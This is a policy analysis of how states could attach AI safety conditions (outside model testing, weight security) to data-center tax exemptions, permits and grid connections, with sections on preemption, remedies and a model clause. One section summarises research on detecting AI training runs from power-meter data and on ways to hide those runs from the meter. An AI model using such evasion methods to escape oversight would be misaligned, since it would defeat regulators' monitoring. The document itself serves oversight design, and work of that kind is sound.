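| Outside tests of models trained on the tax-exempt servers | AI regulation, though linked to the site | High |
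| A safety framework for every model the company makes | AI regulation | Highest |

The legislative framework that the White House released in March 2026 was less favorable to safety conditions than the exception. It urged Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it described as inherently interstate, but to preserve their zoning power over where AI infrastructure goes. Under that plan, a county could still decide whether to allow a data center on a given site, but it would struggle to use that decision to set terms for the models inside.

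### The bills in Congress

Congress has resisted broad preemption before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. More recent proposals pair preemption with federal safety rules to win support.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would bar states for three years from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". It would also make large AI developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face twice-yearly audits. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections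 for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The word "targeting" would matter a great deal to a safety condition. A statute that names frontier models and specifies tests for them targets their development in any ordinary sense. A state could respond that its tax law targets servers, and that a company can avoid the condition by paying sales tax like everyone else. But the AI developer would probably have the better argument unless the final text explicitly protected tax incentives.

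A ban on enforcement could also affect agreements that companies had signed, and a state might have to keep honoring a tax exemption after losing the power to enforce the safety commitment it received in return. If the tax law already ends the exemption for new purchases when a court strikes down the condition, legislators could extend that clause to cover federal preemption. A three-year freeze might do limited damage to a well-written condition, because it would end before a campus that replaces its servers every five years reached its first replacement.

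Senate negotiators went further on safety in September. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If such a law worked, advocates would have less need for state conditions, because tax breaks don't give states the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. But if federal officials seldom used their power to block models, the country would have lost the state conditions and gained little in return.

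In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

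Congress has dozens of other AI bills to consider (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Any bill that has not passed lapses when a new Congress convenes in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Advocates could then ask for a sentence preserving each state's freedom to set terms for its own tax exemptions. They would have a harder time protecting safety terms in permits, because the industry could fairly describe those as regulation.

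### California's nuclear moratorium

If Congress took over the regulation of AI safety, nuclear power would probably be the best guide to what states could still do. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the federal government regulates the radiation safety of nuclear plants. States decide whether they need more electricity, what kinds of plants should produce it and where the plants should go.

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven method for permanently disposing of high-level waste. Utilities sued, arguing that this was a safety law and that only the federal government could make one. The Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

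California had argued that the waste problem was economic because, without a disposal method, spent fuel could fill the available storage and force plants to shut down, leaving customers to pay for replacement power. The Court accepted that explanation and declined to look for a hidden motive, partly because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. It also saw little point in striking down the law when California could still refuse to approve nuclear plants for economic reasons.

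The ruling would help a state that wanted to refuse data centers more than one that wanted to attach safety conditions to them. The Court wrote that a moratorium based on safety concerns would have been invalid. It added that California could not regulate how companies built or operated a nuclear plant, even for economic reasons. If Congress divided power over AI in the same way, a state could turn down a data center because it would raise electric bills, but could not approve one on condition that the tenant test its models.

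A state might try to justify its safety condition on economic grounds, arguing that an AI developer forced to withdraw a dangerous model might stop paying for its power and leave other customers with the cost of a new substation. But a court might doubt that explanation, since a large deposit would address the risk more directly than a test for biological weapons. In *Entergy v. Shumlin* (2013), the record included a legislator's suggestion that they find another word for safety, and a federal appeals court struck down the Vermont laws at issue, which gave legislators a veto over the continued operation of the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant.

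The Supreme Court later showed less interest in motives. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), a company that wanted to mine a large uranium deposit in Virginia challenged the state's ban on uranium mining. It argued that the state was really worried about radiation from processing the ore and storing the waste, which federal law regulates. The Court upheld the ban 6–3. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three justices, reasoned that federal law left mining on private land to the states and refused to examine why legislators had banned it. Three others agreed about mining but thought he had written more about motives than the case required.

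After *Virginia Uranium*, the activity a state regulates may matter more than its reasons for regulating it. That would help a state defend rules about a data center's building and power supply, even if some legislators supported them because they feared AI. It would not help much with a condition that directly regulated model testing, because Congress would have taken over that part of the field.

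### A taxi franchise and a strike

A labor law case is a more direct warning about attaching conditions to approvals. In 1981 the company that ran Yellow Cab in Los Angeles needed the city to renew its franchise while its drivers were on strike. The city council said it would renew the franchise only if the company settled the strike by a deadline. The company did not, and its franchise expired.

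The Supreme Court ruled for the company in *Golden State Transit v. Los Angeles* (1986). In federal labor law, Congress set rules for bargaining but deliberately left each side free to hold out for better terms. The city had taken that freedom away from the company, and its ordinary power to regulate taxis did not justify doing so. In 1989, the Court ruled that the company could seek damages from the city. Not every preempted condition exposes a government to damages, but the possibility could frighten a small city negotiating with a very large company.

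A safety condition in a permit works the same way, because a city uses an approval it controls to influence conduct it may have no power to regulate. If Congress decided to leave AI development free of state rules, an AI developer would cite the taxi case against any city that demanded model tests in return for a rezoning.

Labor law has its own market-participant exception for states that manage their own projects. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Court struck down Wisconsin's refusal to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. The Court found that the state was using its purchasing to punish labor violations, though the state said it was only choosing its suppliers. In the 1993 case known as *Boston Harbor*, a Massachusetts agency cleaning up the harbor required its contractors to accept a labor agreement that banned strikes on the project.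 The Court allowed this because the agency was trying to get its own work done, as a private owner might.

By that reasoning, a state that built a data center for its universities could probably require its tenants to protect model weights. A sales-tax exemption that excludes every AI developer without an approved safety record looks more like the Wisconsin rule. Companies can decline the exemption, but that does not help the state's case much. California had barred employers from using state grant money to argue for or against unions. Employers did not have to take the grants, but the Court still held in *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008) that federal labor law preempted the restriction.

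These rulings all depended on the National Labor Relations Act, and no comparable federal statute protects AI developers today. They still matter because a future federal AI law might not mention tax exemptions or permits, and a court would then have to decide whether a state was lawfully spending its own money or indirectly regulating AI.

### Who controls a large data center's grid connection

Federal law already limits what states can do with one of the approvals, the large-load interconnection. The Federal Power Act gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity, while states regulate retail sales and local distribution. A data center usually buys its electricity at retail, but a very large one may connect directly to the high-voltage transmission system, so both levels of government can claim authority over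 the connection.

States have historically regulated retail customers' grid connections, and FERC had never asserted jurisdiction over them, according to Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright tried to change that by directing FERC to consider a national rule (docket RM26-4). The Energy Department argued that FERC had jurisdiction over large loads that connect directly to the interstate transmission system. The department proposed standard procedures for facilities of 20 megawatts or more (White & Case, *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*), but state regulators objected.

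FERC took a narrower approach on June 18, 2026. It ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. One of the six, PJM, serves Virginia and much of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic. It expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of them. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC claimed exclusive authority over how PJM studies the transmission service that a large load needs. It left to the states the terms of retail sales to large customers, the choice of which companies may make those sales, and the siting and construction of the project.

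FERC has not decided how far its jurisdiction extends over other aspects of connecting large loads, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026). Docket RM26-4 remains open, and FERC could still use it to issue a nationwide rule, according to McGuireWoods' *FERC Issues Section 206 Show Cause Orders*. White & Case reported that Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would use its full authority over transmission "if our hand is forced".

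A state would therefore do best to attach a safety condition to a decision that FERC has left to the states. For example, a legislature could forbid a utility to begin retail service to a frontier training center until the AI developer had completed its tests. Making PJM wait for those tests before studying the connection would be much riskier, because the state would be interfering with a process that FERC considers its own and wants grid operators to finish within 60 to 90 days. If FERC later claimed authority over the physical connection too, a condition on retail service might also be at risk. A condition on siting would be safer from FERC, but it would still face the limits of zoning law.

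The Federal Power Act creates a separate problem because it forbids "unduly discriminatory or preferential" terms for interstate transmission. Grid operators must generally treat similar customers alike unless they have a relevant reason to distinguish them. Suppose two 200-megawatt data centers ask to connect to the same line, one to train a frontier model and the other to store medical records. If they would draw power in the same way, the operator has no electrical reason to make only the first wait for a safety certificate. If training would cause sudden swings in demand, the operator could justify requiring batteries or better controls, but not the certificate.

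The same rule would hinder the proposal to connect data centers sooner if they meet safety standards. A grid operator under FERC's jurisdiction would have to explain why model testing entitled one customer to connect before another.

FERC recently applied the rule to a distinction much more closely related to electricity than AI safety testing is. PJM wanted to cut power during shortages to large loads that had not brought new generation to match their demand. On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The decision left the issue largely to the states (SEJ, 2026, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*). If a grid operator cannot easily favor customers who bring their own power, it would have little chance of favoring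 those who test their AI models.

The rules for connecting large loads to the grid are still changing. Five grid operators proposed new ones in November (Patel 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM wants to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A legislature that writes a grid condition now may have to revise it once FERC rules on these proposals.

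Texas has more room to act because its main grid is largely separate from the interstate system and mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction. Its legislature could require a safety condition for large-load interconnections without the same conflict over transmission rules. A federal statute that preempted state AI laws would still apply there.

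## What would make a safety condition enforceable?

A state can enforce a safety condition if it can tell when an AI developer has broken it and can then impose a loss the developer wants to avoid. Both are difficult when the company that signed the agreement is only the developer's landlord. Existing data-center agreements often have this problem, even though they cover noise, water and jobs, which are much easier to check than the safety of an AI model.

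### Four conditions, from weakest to strongest

| Condition | What counts as a breach | Who could detect it | Expertise the state needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general pledge to develop AI safely | Almost nothing short of a disaster | Nobody, reliably | Very little, because there is nothing specific to check |
| Certified compliance with the company's published safety framework | A false certificate, a skipped step, or a weaker framework adopted without consent | Employees, watchdog groups, a state AI office | Lawyers and a few people who understand model testing |
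| An audited security standard for model weights | Failing a named requirement and missing the deadline to fix it | Accredited auditors, and hackers hired to test the defenses | Staff who can choose auditors and question their reports |
| Outside testing before a model is trained or run at the site | Starting without an assessment, or running a model that failed | Outside testers, with help from power meters and computing records | Specialists in AI, biology and cyberattacks, mostly on contract |

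A vague pledge is weak because a company can nearly always argue that it kept it. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, signed an agreement with the owners of two planned data-center campuses in late 2025, and parts of it are vague. For example, the owners must "reasonably maximize" their capture of rainwater. *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development*, an analysis from Columbia Law School's Sabin Center, found that such wording makes the agreement harder to enforce. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" would be even harder to enforce. It might help an attorney general show that a company had misled the public, but California did not need a data-center agreement to make that accusation when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's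 Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework. In September, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An outside group can notice a missing document without access to the model, but it would have much more trouble finding out whether the company had run its internal tests properly. Because the company writes the framework, the condition should refer to a particular version and require the state's consent before the company weakens it.

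The City of Lancaster's draft *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025) lets a building's owner satisfy its clean-energy duty for the full 20-year term before the data center opens, with a tenant's certificate that the tenant has a ten-year contract for clean power. An AI developer will train many models in 20 years, so it should have to certify its compliance with a safety condition at least once a year and again for each new model.

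A security standard suits a data-center approval well because much of the work of protecting model weights happens in the building. The research organization RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company had yet reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies may have improved since, but a condition should still set a deadline for each level instead of demanding the highest one immediately. An audit of one campus has limited value if the company keeps copies of the same model elsewhere, because a thief needs only one copy.

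Outside testing would do the most to reduce risk. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the company would need to pass two checks. Before training, it would give the state a structured argument that the training run would be acceptably safe. Belfield compares this to the "safety cases" that governments require for nuclear power plants. The argument would cover the model's expected abilities, the security around it and the plans for testing it. Outside experts would test the finished model before the company ran it for users.

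The condition must specify which test results would stop the company from going ahead. The lease terms in Biden's order did not do this. The condition must also set how much the company may change a tested model before retesting it. Without such a rule, the state might demand a full test for every minor update, or let one old report cover a much more capable model.

A state should define a breach of any condition by what the company failed to do, not by the harm that followed. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. Legislators can require a test report before a model runs, even though they cannot list every way it might cause harm.

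Most states could not hire all the specialists they would need, but they could share a list of approved evaluators with California, New York and Illinois, which already have frontier AI laws.

### Checking what happens inside a data center

A state might be able to use a power meter to detect when a data center is training a large model. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Answering users' requests does not produce such a steady rhythm.

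Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated data centers. A meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. The method also wrongly flagged 1% of five-minute periods in which the data center was mainly serving users. That would mean about three false alarms a day, so a regulator should not accuse anyone based on a single flagged period.

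The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding a training run. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically, which hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale experiments, hiding the training also required 93% to 267% more computation to produce an equally good model.

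These results are promising, but nobody has shown the method works as well at a real data center. Other equipment with a regular cycle can look like training. The simulations also gave one main job 90% of the computing power, but several tenants might share a real building more evenly. A state could reduce that problem by requiring a separate meter for each tenant that trains frontier models.

A meter cannot identify a model or show whether anyone tested it. Cloud companies' records would help identify the model. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much computation it has used. Without seeing the customer's code and data, however, the companies could not confirm that it had run a particular safety test.

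A regulator could still combine the two kinds of evidence. If the meter and the records suggested a very large training run, the state would check whether the AI developer had filed its assessment. If it had not, the company would be in breach, even if the state knew nothing else about the model.

It is harder to check that the model running in the building is the one the experts tested. Heim and colleagues suggested that "confidential computing" might eventually let customers prove such details without revealing sensitive data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examined security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. It found that governments would need significant research progress before they could verify compliance confidently.

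For now, employees are probably the best source of information about a skipped test. A condition could protect them from retaliation and pay them a share of any tax the state recovered. Occasional inspections would be much less useful. El Paso, Texas, can inspect its data center only once a year, with company staff as escorts, according to *Before Breaking Ground*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of ten agreements between local governments and data-center companies.

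### When the company that signs does not control the model

Lancaster's draft agreement is between the city and three limited liability companies that own the land. It identifies CoreWeave, a cloud company, as the first tenant, but CoreWeave is not a party. An AI developer that used the building to train a model could therefore be a tenant's customer, with no direct agreement with either the city or the landowners.

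The owners also have investors. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) described a joint venture between affiliates of Chirisa Technology Parks and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital and Machine Investment Group. The agreement generally limits each owner's liability to its interest in the property, so the city could not collect from these investors if that interest was worth too little.

This arrangement works reasonably well for noise, because the owner controls the building and the building can't leave. It would work badly for AI safety. Suppose Lancaster had wanted CoreWeave's customers to test their models. The duty would have had to pass through three contracts:

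1. The city's agreement would require the owner to include the duty in its lease.
2. The lease would require CoreWeave to refuse computing capacity to any frontier AI developer that had not accepted the duty.
3. CoreWeave's service contract would require the AI developer to test its models, and would let CoreWeave suspend service if it did not.

If a separate operator ran the building, there would be a fourth contract. The duty fails if any company leaves it out of its contract or declines to enforce it. CoreWeave planned to invest $6 billion in Lancaster, according to CommercialSearch's *CoreWeave to Deploy $6B for Pennsylvania Data Center*. A landlord would be reluctant to threaten such a valuable tenant over a test that didn't benefit the landlord.

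The government could be given a right to enforce the lease and the service contract, even though it is not a party to either. A simpler solution is for the AI developer to sign an agreement directly with the state, as tenants in Virginia already do to buy servers tax-free. The builder and operator would then only have to prevent a frontier AI developer from using the computers until it had signed, which is easy to check.

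The state must also know who the AI developer is. LeRoy (2026) notes in *‘Community Benefits’ from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order* that 25 of the 31 Virginia communities with data centers had signed confidentiality agreements. He wants applications to be public for 90 days and to name the company that will use the facility, not just a builder or a shell company. That would help if the builder already has a tenant. Otherwise, the duty should begin when one arrives. At Lancaster's western campus, the owner must already submit noise and emergency plans within 60 days of signing a lease. For AI safety, 60 days after the lease could be too late, so the AI developer should sign the safety condition before it uses the computers.

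If several tenants share a building, each should be responsible only for its own conduct. A hospital that stores records there should not lose its tax exemption because another tenant, an AI developer, skipped a test. Tenants that neither train nor run frontier models could sign a short statement saying so.

A safety condition can also become unenforceable if it doesn't bind a new tenant. The Federation of American Scientists found that companies can often transfer their interests without the local government's consent. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, must approve most transfers, but not a lease of part of the project. Frederick County, Maryland, has stronger terms, which require its written approval for any transfer and bind later owners to the obligations.

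The World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* recommends that parent companies sign these agreements too, and that every duty pass automatically to later buyers, operators and tenants. A parent's signature would help if a shell company went bankrupt. The automatic transfer is less reliable for AI safety, because a contract does not normally bind a company that never agreed to it. Property law can bind later holders of the land to some promises, but usually only to promises about the land. A promise to test AI models probably would not qualify, so each new AI developer should have to sign the agreement.

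A company may train a model in one state and run it in another, so the condition should cover every frontier model that the company either trains or runs at the site. It would not cover models that the company trains and runs entirely elsewhere. To decide whether a model is large enough to be covered, the state should count all the computation used to train it, including computation at other sites. Otherwise a company could divide the training among several campuses and stay below the threshold at each.

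### The remedies a state could use

At least one data-center agreement already includes a clawback. Marysville, Ohio, can recover up to all of the tax for three years if its data center stops operating for more than a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A lien on the property secures the city's claim if the company has no cash. A clawback tied to a safety condition might recover very little if it covered only the last two years, because companies may buy most of their servers at once and replace them after about five years. A five-year clawback would usually cover a full set of servers.

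Withholding future exemptions is easier, since the state does not have to collect any money. But the company can avoid much of the loss by putting its next servers in another state that offers an exemption.

Damages compensate a government for its losses, and a city would struggle to show what it lost when a company skipped a safety test. A contract can set the amount in advance. The World Resources Institute reports that if a planned data center in St. Louis produces less tax than projected, the company must pay the city $15,000 for every $100,000 of the shortfall. Courts generally enforce such terms only if the amount is a reasonable estimate of the loss. Nobody can make a good estimate for a skipped test, so a legislature would do better to put the penalty in the tax statute.

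A state could also order a utility to reduce the campus's power, a milder step than closing the building. If idle equipment costs a one-gigawatt campus $500 million a month, as in the earlier estimate, cutting its power by a tenth would cost about $50 million a month. The legislature would have to authorize the cut, and the operator would need to be able to limit it to the servers of the company that broke its promise. Otherwise the cut would also penalize other tenants.

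Permit revocation is the most severe remedy, and for that reason the one that officials are least likely to use.

Whatever the penalty, the state should secure the money in advance. Lancaster's draft does this for the clean-energy duty by requiring a $10 million letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay that the city can collect on without first winning a lawsuit. The method is sound, though the amount is tiny beside CoreWeave's planned $6 billion investment.

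### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters a company that thinks only about money if

*p* × *L* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that the company will have to pay, *L* is its loss if it does, and *G* is its gain from the breach.

Suppose a safety condition required an AI developer to leave a one-gigawatt campus idle for a month while it waited for outside tests. Breaking the condition would save it about $500 million. That is a high estimate, because the developer could probably use the computers for something else. The table shows how likely each penalty would have to be to deter the breach.

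| Penalty | Loss to the company | Chance of payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine under SB 53 | $1 million | Not enough even if certain |
| One average year of the sales-tax exemption | $350 million | Not enough even if certain |
| Exemption on the next full set of servers, five years away | $1.2 billion in today's money | 42% |
| Immediate repayment of the last five years' savings | $1.76 billion | 28% |
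| Both repayment and loss of the next exemption | About $3 billion | 17% |

The third row uses a discount rate of 8% a year, and it assumes that the company cannot get an exemption elsewhere.

The chance that the company repays depends on politics as well as detection. If a state has a 50% chance of noticing the breach and a 50% chance of collecting if it does, the company has a 25% chance of paying. The expected cost of repayment is then $440 million, which is less than the gain from the breach. Raising either chance to 60% would raise the expected cost to $528 million, just enough to deter the breach.

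Faster tests would also help. If the tests took a week, the company would gain only about $115 million by skipping them, and a 7% chance of having to repay $1.76 billion would be enough to deter it. A state may therefore improve compliance more by hiring more testers than by doubling its penalties.

Real companies also care about their reputations, and many of their employees care about safety, so compliance is more likely than the arithmetic implies. But a company in a close race might value a month's lead at much more than $500 million.

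### What happened to promises about jobs

States sometimes recover money from companies that break their promises. Records from the Maryland Department of Commerce show that Under Armour, the sportswear company, fell 344 jobs short of the target for a $2 million incentive. At $4,000 a job, it owed $1,376,000. It had already repaid $1,264,000 after an earlier clawback, so the state collected the remaining $112,000 in 2025. Mosaic Learning repaid its full $300,000, but the state waived the interest after the company blamed the pandemic.

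The Under Armour penalty was easy to calculate because the agreement set a price for each missing job. A few data-center agreements have similar terms. In El Paso, the company receives a smaller tax benefit if it employs fewer than 50 people full time. In Warrenton, Missouri, it must make extra payments if it misses its targets for jobs and wages. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that none of the ten agreements it reviewed had binding job requirements, but its own descriptions of these two suggest that they did. A safety condition could likewise set a fixed charge for each week that a test report is late.

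Officials can also avoid a clawback by changing the promise. Nonprofit Quarterly described a Texas agreement that officials and the company amended one day before the deadline to require fewer jobs. In New York, a 2016 state audit found that staff regularly lowered companies' job targets to match the number the companies had created. A safety regulator could similarly approve a weaker test just before a company failed the original one. To make this harder, the state should have to publish any change and hold a hearing before it takes effect.

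Outsiders can't object when a company breaks its subsidy terms if they don't know which companies received subsidies. Of 36 states with data-center subsidies, only 11 disclose which companies receive them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*. Good Jobs First's 2012 study *Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers* found that every state did at least a little to enforce its subsidy terms, but none had sound and consistent procedures in all its major programs.

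Evidence on whether clawbacks change company behavior is mixed. *The Employment Effects of State Hiring Credits* (Neumark and Grijalva, 2015) compared job growth in states with and without various hiring tax credits. Many types of credit had no positive effect, but credits that states could take back when companies missed their goals appeared to increase employment. The states with these credits may have differed from others in ways the study could not fully control for.

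*The effect of economic development incentives and clawback provisions on job creation* (Jensen, 2017) compared companies that received incentives in Maryland and Virginia with similar companies that did not. The incentives had essentially no effect on jobs. Excluding the companies that had faced clawbacks did not improve the result, so those companies alone do not explain the programs' failure. Some of the others may have met their targets by hiring people they would have hired anyway. A safety condition could fail in the same way if it required only the tests that an AI developer already planned to run.

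The two studies give advocates some reason to include a clawback, but little reason to rely on it alone. Neither measured whether the threat of a clawback makes a company keep a particular promise.

### Why officials hesitate to close a finished data center

Lancaster could ask a court to shut down a data center that broke its agreement. The City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* calls this the strongest remedy available. The owner would first have 30 to 60 days to fix the problem, and a judge would then probably weigh the harm of the breach against the harm of closing the building.

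Officials would weigh the local harm before closing a data center for violating a safety condition. St. Louis expects its planned data center to generate $432.3 million in local taxes over ten years, including more than $206 million for public schools. Closing it for a year would cost about $43 million in taxes, nearly half of it from the schools. It would also hurt employees and other tenants who had done nothing wrong. The people protected from a dangerous model would mostly live elsewhere and might never know they had been at risk.

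A small city might also run out of money for lawyers before a large company does. Columbia Law School considers a lack of resources the biggest obstacle to local enforcement. Lenders also complicate enforcement, because closing a building threatens the loan that paid for it. The agreement in DeKalb, Illinois, gives lenders 120 days to fix a company's default.

AI developers can weigh a penalty by how likely they think it is. A one-year shutdown might cost a developer $6 billion, but if it sees only a 2% chance of one, the expected cost is $120 million. A 30% chance of having to repay $1.76 billion is a stronger deterrent because its expected cost is $528 million, more than four times as much.

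A state can make enforcement more likely by letting the benefit expire automatically. Suppose the exemption for new servers lapsed each year unless the AI developer filed its test reports. If the reports were missing, the benefit would end without officials having to vote for a penalty, and the company would have to persuade them to make an exception publicly.

### A model clause

The following clause is for a state sales-tax exemption. The statute would need to define a frontier model, approve evaluators and set the risk limits.

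1. The operator shall not let a frontier AI developer use computing capacity at the site, directly or through a cloud company, until the AI developer has signed this clause.
2. The AI developer shall give the state an approved evaluator's risk assessment before it trains a frontier model at the site. It shall give the state an approved evaluator's test report before it runs a frontier model there, or releases one that it trained there. It shall not run or release such a model if the report finds that the model exceeds a risk limit.
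3. The operator shall meter each frontier AI developer's power separately and give the state the readings on request.
4. New servers for the AI developer's use qualify for the exemption only if, within the past 12 months, the AI developer has certified its compliance and filed every report then due.
5. If the AI developer breaks paragraph 2, it shall pay the state an amount equal to the tax saved on the servers it used at the site during the previous five years. It shall secure this amount with a letter of credit. Other tenants keep their exemptions.
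6. The state may waive or weaken these terms only after it publishes the proposed change and holds a public hearing.

Paragraph 5 makes the AI developer pay even if a cloud company bought the servers and claimed the exemption. At an annual fee of 1%, a $1.76 billion letter of credit would cost the developer $17.6 million a year. A state could accept a smaller letter from a company with a strong balance sheet, but it would then have to sue for the rest.

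The clause has several weaknesses that better drafting would not fix. An AI developer can avoid it by using a data center that does not claim the exemption, though giving up the exemption would cost a one-gigawatt campus about $1.76 billion for each set of servers. The developer can also train and run its most dangerous model elsewhere. Paragraph 2 regulates AI models directly, so it might not survive if Congress overrode state AI laws. The state could remove that paragraph and require only secure storage of model weights, but it would then learn much less about what the models can do.

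The clause also depends on good evaluators. There may be few of them, and they may hope for other work from the companies whose models they test. The state could choose the evaluator for each model and pay it from a fee charged to all frontier AI developers. Even an independent evaluator could miss a dangerous ability, and the developer could then release the model without breaching the clause.

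## How would the industry respond?

The model clause binds only the operator and the AI developer, but other companies would influence whether a state adopted it. For example, several companies have a stake in a data-center campus in Saline Township, Michigan. The builder Related Digital is developing it for OpenAI and for Oracle, which rents out computing capacity. The utility DTE Energy expects the campus to draw more than a gigawatt, about a quarter of DTE's current peak capacity, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026).

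These companies want different things from an approval. The last column of the table is a prediction from their interests.

| Company | What it wants from an approval | What a safety condition would cost it | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Computing capacity, soon | Tests, waiting and disclosure | Accept if its rivals face the same terms, otherwise look elsewhere |
| Cloud company | Tax-free servers and customers to use them | The work of checking on customers and perhaps cutting them off | Lobby for a narrower duty |
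| Builder | A permit, a tenant and a loan | The risk of losing the tenant or paying for its conduct | Choose another site, or sue if a board refuses |
| Utility | A large, reliable customer | Delay, and the job of enforcing rules about AI | Ask the legislature to give the job to someone else |

Some companies would have to both obey the condition and enforce it against competitors. Microsoft, for example, trains its own models and also rents computing capacity to other AI developers. Those developers might reasonably object to telling Microsoft when they plan to train a new model.

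### Promises about power and promises about safety

Companies have readily accepted site conditions on electricity. In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They agreed to build, bring or buy new power for their data centers and to pay for the equipment that delivers it. Nearly 200 companies, utilities and governors have now signed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge to prevent data center costs hitting households*. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) calls the pledge a guarantee that data centers will not raise household electricity costs. But as Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data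 Center Power, Grid Upgrades* notes, the pledge is a non-regulatory agreement, so a household whose bill rises probably cannot enforce it.

The pledge was fairly cheap for the companies. According to the Institute for Progress's figures, a 20% increase in the price of power would raise the yearly cost of an AI chip by only about 1%. A company can also calculate that cost before it builds, which it cannot do for a safety condition that might one day keep a finished model off the market.

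In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The White House has since given frontier AI developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Most of the signatories would probably agree to a state condition that asked only for an outside auditor, since they have already promised one. The state would mainly gain the power to penalize a company that broke that promise.

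Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants much stronger rules. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation based on five principles:

- AI developers would have to assess the risks of their frontier models. The duty would begin when a company starts training a model or using it internally, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
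- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.
- An agency would hold back models that reached specified levels of capability without matching safeguards.

Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, and he intends his principles for state laws too, Parekh reported. These views should make Anthropic the AI developer most likely to accept a demanding safety condition. But the bill Anthropic circulated in October would have overridden some state laws, so the company's support for state rules is still untested.

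Other AI companies have endorsed regulation in vaguer terms. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, but named no government body to enforce them. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said there was "no path forward without regulation" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

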